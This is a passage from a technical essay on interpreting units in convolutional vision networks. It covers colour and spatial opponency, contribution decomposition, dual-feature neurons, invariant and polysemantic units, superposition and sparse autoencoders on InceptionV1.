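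The number of opponent units also depends on the bias if outputs are compared after rectification, as Harris and colleagues appear to do. Take the kernel (1, −1) and the two stimuli (1, 0) and (0, 1). With a bias of 0, a black image gives an output of 0, and the unit counts as non-opponent because no rectified output can be lower. With a bias of 0.5, the black image gives 0.5 and the two stimuli give 1.5 and 0, so the unit counts as opponent even though its kernel is the same. Harris and colleagues also set no minimum size for a change, so a unit that dips slightly below the baseline counts the same as one that falls to zero.

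The study applied the test to Retina-Net, a small network with two "retinal" layers followed by up to four "ventral" layers and a classifier. The second retinal layer is a bottleneck of between 1 and 32 channels. For each combination of bottleneck width and ventral depth, the study used ten networks trained on colour CIFAR-10 images. Including control experiments, it covers 2,490 networks in nine settings.

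A picture of a unit's weights can differ greatly from its responses, as it did in one network with a four-channel bottleneck. For each of the four units, Harris and colleagues drew the gradient of the response at a nearly black, uniform image, which is similar to drawing the expanded weights. Three units looked like grey edge detectors, and the fourth looked like a colour-opponent spot, with one colour in the centre and another around it. In the tests, however, the three grey-looking units were opponent for both colour and space. The fourth was opponent for neither, and responded above its baseline to every grating and every hue, most strongly to blue. The pictures were noisy, and Harris and colleagues say their interpretation is debatable.

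Across the networks, almost all units in a narrow bottleneck were both spatially and colour opponent, while most units in the next layer were non-opponent. With wider bottlenecks in the deeper networks, the mix of opponent and non-opponent units was about the same in every layer. Spatial opponency was lower in the last convolutional layer and higher in the one before it. The share of opponent units therefore depends on the architecture as well as on the images, though these figures don't transfer to AlexNet or VGG16, which are much larger and have no such bottleneck.

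Beyond the first layer, we can no longer infer the signs of a unit's own weights from its opponency. Suppose a first-layer unit computes h = ReLU(1 − x), so that it responds to darkness, and a second-layer unit has a single weight of 1 on h. Changing the pixel x from dark (0) to bright (1) lowers the second-layer unit's response from 1 to 0, even though that unit has no negative weights.

### Contributions to the final output

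The signs of weights and effects match even less well when one follows a unit's influence all the way to the classifier. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured this influence in ResNet-50. For a given image, a unit's contribution is positive if its activity raises the score of the winning class and negative if its activity lowers that score.

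Melander and colleagues computed the contributions with integrated gradients. This method multiplies the change in a unit's output, from a baseline to its value for the image, by the average gradient of the score along the path between them. They averaged over ten steps. Unlike the gradient at a single image, the average reflects rectifiers that switch on or off along the path. A layer's contributions add up to the score minus its baseline value. For each channel, they summed the positive and negative contributions separately over all positions, and repeated this for 50,000 photographs.

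In the early layers, the positive and negative totals were highly correlated within channels, so channels with large positive contributions also had large negative ones. The correlation weakened steadily with depth. Deeper channels tended more towards one sign, and fewer of them mattered for any one image.

Melander and colleagues suggest this may happen because neighbouring edges and textures are strongly correlated, so early channels have to contribute with both signs to remove the redundancy. They compare this to retinal cells that respond to a centre and subtract its surround. The correlation between the two totals could also arise because a channel that is active at many positions, or has large outgoing weights, will tend to have large totals of both signs even if it removes no redundancy. Comparing the totals with each channel's overall activity would help separate the two explanations.

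Melander and colleagues stress that a channel's contribution can differ in sign from its weight. If a channel has an output of 2 and feeds a later unit with a weight of 1, and that unit feeds the class score with a weight of −3, the channel contributes 2 × 1 × (−3) = −6. The same channel would contribute positively to another class if the later unit had a positive weight for that class. The separation with depth therefore describes how ResNet-50 uses its channels, and deeper kernels could still be as mixed in sign as early ones.

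In the layer just below a unit, by contrast, the products that make up E⁺ and E⁻ have the same signs as the weights, so these local totals are more useful for reading an early kernel.

### Neurons with an exciting and a suppressing feature

Fu points out that negative responses have no direct counterpart in brain recordings, since a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero times per second. But a neuron that fires steadily without a preferred stimulus can fall below its usual rate. Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2026) report in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* that many neurons in macaque V1 and V4 have an elevated baseline rate, with one visual feature that raises a neuron's firing and a different one that lowers it. This differs from the traditional view that a sensory neuron responds to its preferred stimulus and ignores the rest.

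A minimising image is more informative when the unit has a high baseline. If a neuron's rate is ReLU(w·x + 10), a suppressing feature can lower it from 10 to 0, and the whole change can affect the neurons it feeds. The curve detector in InceptionV1 is rarely active, so most of its suppression never reaches the next layer. The objection that rectification discards the information in minimising images is therefore strong for the curve detector but much weaker for a neuron or artificial unit that is usually active.

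*Dual-feature selectivity* relies on digital twins, networks trained to predict each neuron's recorded responses to images. Researchers can use a twin to search for the most and least activating images among far more candidates than an animal could view. According to a published review of the paper, the recordings also covered three visual areas in mice, and the researchers validated the finding in both species.

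In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used twins built from these macaque recordings to test whether words can describe both features. They studied 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4. For each neuron, they used the twin to select, from 1.2 million ImageNet images, the 15 that activate it most and the 15 that activate it least. A language model turned captions of these images into a short description of what excites the neuron and another of what suppresses it. An image generator then made new pictures from the descriptions, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

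In V4, pictures made from the exciting description drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, and pictures made from the suppressing description drove 97.6% below the 5th percentile. Random photographs passed the upper threshold for only about 10% of neurons. In V1, the exciting descriptions worked about as well as in V4, but the suppressing ones worked for only 56% of neurons. Lad and colleagues suggest that what suppresses a V1 neuron may be too fine-grained to put into words. The comparison between the two areas is not exact because the V1 images were grey and the V4 images were in colour.

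The high V4 figures are evidence against diffuse suppression there, since a short description could hardly produce suppression so reliably if almost anything suppressed the neuron. But the same twin chose the original images and judged the new ones, so an error in the twin could affect both steps. The percentages describe predicted responses, which recordings from the neurons would have to confirm.

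## Units that respond to several patterns

Some units respond about equally to many different images, so a single preferred input describes them badly. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, call such units multifaceted. A multifaceted unit is invariant if the images all show variants of one pattern, such as stripes of the same width in different positions, and polysemantic if they show unrelated things. One polysemantic unit in mixed4e, a later block of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

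### Invariant units

The visual cortex contains simple cells, which resemble first-layer units, and complex cells, which respond to stripes of one width and angle whatever their phase, meaning wherever the bright and dark bands fall. Hubel and Wiesel, who discovered complex cells, suggested that each one pools several simple cells with different phases. A network can do the same. Take four first-layer units with the same striped kernel, each shifted a quarter of a cycle further than the last, and a second-layer unit with a weight of 1 on each. Its response to stripes with phase φ is

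y = ReLU(cos φ) + ReLU(sin φ) + ReLU(−cos φ) + ReLU(−sin φ) = |cos φ| + |sin φ|

which always lies between 1 and 1.41. With eight first-layer units, an eighth of a cycle apart, the lowest response is 92% of the highest.

The four kernels form two pairs of opposites, which cancel, so the expanded weights are blank, as they were for |a − b|. The invariance is visible in the second-layer kernel, which has equal weights on channels that differ only in phase.

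Gradient ascent tends to miss the invariance, because if the weights are slightly unequal, one phase gives the highest response and the ascent moves towards it. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, built a model complex cell whose response stayed above 80% of its maximum at every phase. Four of six images optimised from random starts showed the same phase. They therefore optimised a batch of images together, maximising

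Σ a(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ · min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here a is the unit's response, P is the probability of the image under a model of natural images, and d is the distance between two images, measured by their activations in the preceding convolutional layer. The last term pushes the two most similar images apart. If it used the average distance instead, half the images could collapse onto one phase and the rest onto the opposite phase. For each unit, Cadena and colleagues chose the largest λ that kept the average response above 90% of the maximum.

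They applied this to the second through eighth convolutions of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG16. In the fifth convolution, where receptive fields are 24 pixels wide, the smallest distance between images at least doubled for every unit and grew a hundredfold for some. Units in a copy with random weights were much less invariant, so most of the effect comes from training.

One unit in that layer responds to a dark grid on a brighter background, whatever the grid's position or orientation. Such a unit has little spatial selectivity, so a weight map's peak or centre of mass can't show where its pattern must lie. Another unit responds to a circular shape in the lower half of its field. The shape's position matters, but its colour and size can vary. To measure phase invariance, Cadena and colleagues tried to optimise an image twice as wide as a unit's field so that every crop of it excited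 the unit. This worked for texture units like the first and failed for shape units like the second.

The wide image also shows a problem with the common practice of optimising a whole channel instead of one unit. One shape unit responds to a circular pattern at the top right with rays pointing to the bottom left, but when every position had to respond, the result was only a field of slanted edges.

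Early layers of ResNet-50 had almost no phase-invariant units, although many units in these layers tolerated small changes of shape. The same kind of weight summary may therefore be more informative about position in ResNet-50 than in VGG-19.

### Polysemantic units

Suppose a unit adds the outputs of two unrelated detectors:

y = ReLU(a·x) + ReLU(b·x)

where a and b are perpendicular patterns of length one. Either pattern alone gives a response of 1, but the best input of length one is (a + b)/√2, which gives 1.41. The preferred input is then a mixture that may never occur in a photograph. If the ascent starts from an image that contains a and slightly suppresses the detector for b, it ends at a alone, because the silent detector contributes no gradient.

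Looking only at the patches that produce a unit's largest responses can also miss a second pattern. If cat faces give responses up to 10 and car fronts up to 7, the hundred largest responses may all come from cats. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) avoids this by dividing the range from zero to the largest response into ten equal intervals and sampling images from each.

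| Evidence | Invariant unit | Polysemantic unit |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel weights | Positive weights on variants of one detector | Positive weights on unrelated detectors |
| Top patches | One pattern that varies in phase, colour or size | Unrelated groups, or only the strongest group |
| Optimised inputs from different starts | Different variants, or the same one repeatedly | Separate patterns or a mixture |

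The distinction also depends on how we describe the patterns. In a late layer of an AlexNet variant, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, found a unit whose optimised image seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver. Its top images also included whales and sharks, so a single pattern, "something underwater", may cover them all. The researchers tried two ways of tracing the response back to the pixels, but neither showed whether the unit was a true mixture.

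### Multifaceted feature visualisation

The method of Nguyen and colleagues gives gradient ascent a different starting image for each group of inputs that excite a unit. For a unit in a convolutional layer, it works as follows:

1. Run 50,000 photographs through the network and keep the 1,000 images or patches that excite the unit most.
2. For each one, record the activations of every channel in the layer at the unit's position. In AlexNet's third layer this gives 384 numbers.
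3. Reduce these lists to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation.
4. Place the images on a flat map with t-SNE, a program that puts images with similar lists close together.
5. Divide the map into k clusters.
6. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
7. Run gradient ascent from each average, with a smoothness prior and small random shifts.

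In their examples, the first two layers showed no noticeably different facets, which the algebra already implies for the first layer. Facets began to differ in the third layer, at first in rotation, pose and colour, and in later layers they showed quite different objects.

The second-layer result is less conclusive. AlexNet's unit 132, for example, responds to its pattern in either contrast, so averaging a cluster that contained both would cancel the pattern before the ascent began. Averaging 15 sets of stripes with random phases leaves only about a quarter of their contrast. The layer's other channels may separate the phases into different clusters, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

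Researchers also choose the number of clusters, so ten images don't imply ten facets. Different starting images can lead to the same result. For one unit in a late layer, images of a photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog. For the bell pepper class, images of stuffed and cut peppers both turned into whole ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may never have learned the stuffing, or that whole peppers are easier for the ascent to reach. A missing facet is therefore weak evidence that the unit doesn't respond to a pattern.

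### More features than units

One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in small networks trained to compress many features into fewer numbers and then recover them. The paper treats a feature as a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably give its own unit.

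Three features can share two units if each feature has its own direction in the plane of the units' responses, 120 degrees from the others:

feature 1: (1, 0)
feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

Feature 1 raises the first unit's response, and the other two features lower it. The next layer recovers a feature by using that feature's two numbers as weights and rectifying the weighted sum.

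| Features present | Responses of the two units | Recovered features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when one feature occurs alone and fails when all three occur together. If each feature is independently present in 5% of cases, a feature that is present occurs alone 90% of the time. If each is present in half of cases, that falls to 25%. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two numbers, it stored only the two most important if features were common. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

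The two units here pass on negative responses, as in their networks. Rectified units cannot, so the three directions would have to fit within a right angle, and at least two would overlap considerably. A negative bias in the next layer can remove some of that overlap.

The next layer's detector for feature 1 has weights of (1, 0) on the two units. Multiplying these by the three feature directions gives its weights on the features, which are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative weights, called interference weights, serve no purpose and exist because the features share units. They matter only when feature 1 occurs together with another feature. In larger layers, interference weights are more numerous but smaller. For example, two random directions in a layer of 100 units typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in magnitude.

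InceptionV1 contains a likely example of superposition. A unit in mixed4c detects cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues point out that the network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing can't be due to a failure to tell them apart. They suggest that mixing the features saves units and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

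It is less clear whether the same happens in early layers. Edges are common in photographs, but Elhage and colleagues note that most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge. For a convolutional unit, how often a feature occurs at one position matters more than how often it occurs somewhere in the image. Superposition isn't the only cause of polysemantic units. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), they also arise in networks with spare capacity, and researchers have not yet measured how much each cause contributes in trained networks.

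### The many small weights

*Visualizing Weights* mostly studies the largest weights and leaves open how much of a unit's behaviour depends on the many small ones. It suggests that polysemantic units could make these small weights important. Suppose a feature raises each of 100 channels by 0.1, and a later unit has a weight of 0.1 on each. Together they contribute 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as one channel with an output of 1 and a weight of 1. A ranking by weight size would list the single channel first and probably leave out the feature spread over the other 100.

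How much small weights contribute to the response depends on how their channels vary together. In a kernel with 20 weights of 1 and 1,180 weights of 0.05, the small weights account for 13% of the variance in the response if all the channels vary independently and by the same amount. If all 1,200 channels instead rise together by 1, the small weights add 59 to the response and the large ones add 20.

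The curve detectors give indirect evidence. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues say they could read a method for detecting curves from the larger weights, but did not understand the role of many smaller ones. The hand-built copy detects drawn curves without reproducing all of the original weights, so many of the small weights are probably unnecessary for that task. But the copy handles changes of colour and texture less well, perhaps partly because it lacks some of the small weights. One could test this by setting a trained unit's weights to zero, smallest first, and recording how its responses to photographs change.

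Discarding small weights wouldn't reliably remove interference. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note with preliminary results, describes two networks with different random starts that each pass 100 features through 20 numbers. The useful weights were positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. On a more complicated task, with 128 features in 16 numbers, useful and interference weights overlapped in size. A better criterion is whether removing a weight increases the network's errors, but testing every weight this way takes a lot of computation.

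In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found both helpful and harmful weights of all sizes in a one-layer language model. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the model's output raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by only about 0.01 nats, although many helpful weights remained.

### Sparse autoencoders on early vision

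If features are spread over several units, one can look for their directions directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a layer's activations x at one image position as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

where each d is a feature's direction, a list with one number per channel, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. There are more features than channels. Training reduces the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total of the f values, so that only a few features are active at once.

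Gorton trained autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1, from conv2d0 to mixed3b, with two to eight times as many features as channels. Mixed3a and mixed3b apply different kernel sizes in parallel branches, and each autoencoder for these layers covered only one branch. For mixed3b this was the 5 by 5 branch, which contains most of the curve detectors.

The known curve units leave gaps between some neighbouring orientations. Gorton found features that closely match the known units and others that respond to curves in several of the gaps, which are shown in a plot but not listed as angles. To check these features, Gorton repeated the drawn-curve test from *Curve Detectors* and plotted the responses around a circle. The new features responded most strongly at orientations where no single unit's response peaked.

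This is good evidence about what the new features respond to, but weaker evidence that the network uses them as separate features. Suppose a curve halfway between two units' preferred orientations gives each an output of 0.5. Describing it with one feature per unit gives a penalty of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A single new feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) describes it just as well with a strength, and so a penalty, of 0.71. The penalty is therefore lower with a feature for the intermediate orientation, even if later layers use only the two original units. Removing the new feature from the layer's activations and measuring the effect on later units would test whether they depend on it. Comparing this with the effect of removing the original two would help to separate the explanations.

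The autoencoders also split some units that had been hard to classify. Unit 44 of conv2d1 split into features for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and complex stripes. A boundary detector in mixed3b that preferred fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur.

The number of patterns a unit appears to contain can depend on the penalty the researcher chooses. Unit 359 of mixed3b responds to curves at two very different orientations. Gorton's first autoencoder produced two features that each responded to one curve and a third that responded to both. In two further autoencoders with increasingly high penalties, the double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and the trend is consistent with that.

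Gorton describes the work as a very early report whose examples seem representative, not as a systematic survey. A later experiment in the paper covered all branches of mixed3b and found many features spread across them. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 by 5 branch, so an autoencoder for one branch must miss some features. Curve features were among the most concentrated. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work with autoencoders that allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once. It reports examples of features spread across layers as well as branches, and calls for automated methods to survey the whole network.

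### Units or features

The main argument for replacing units with features is that polysemantic units make weights hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, Olah and colleagues note in *Zoom In*, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that one cannot consider separately. Describing weights by feature can make them simpler. Suppose feature A gives two units outputs of (1, 1) and feature B gives them (1, 0). A later unit with weights (1, −1) then has a weight of 0 on A and 1 on B. It therefore detects B, although its kernel, read unit by unit, seems to combine excitation from a mixture of A and B with suppression from A.

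However, features, like weight factors, fit badly with rectification, which acts on each unit separately. Elhage and colleagues argue that this favors features that line up with units, though it doesn't guarantee that they will. Units and their weights are also fixed parts of the network, while an autoencoder's features change with its settings and only approximate the units' activations.

Many units in early layers already have a clear interpretation, so it makes sense to start with the units. An autoencoder is most useful when the images that moderately activate a unit show unrelated patterns, or when a family of detectors has a gap. Its features need the same checks as the units, including tests with drawn stimuli and with photographs that produce weak as well as strong responses. A claim about how the network works also requires evidence that changing a feature alters later responses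 in the way expected from its weights.
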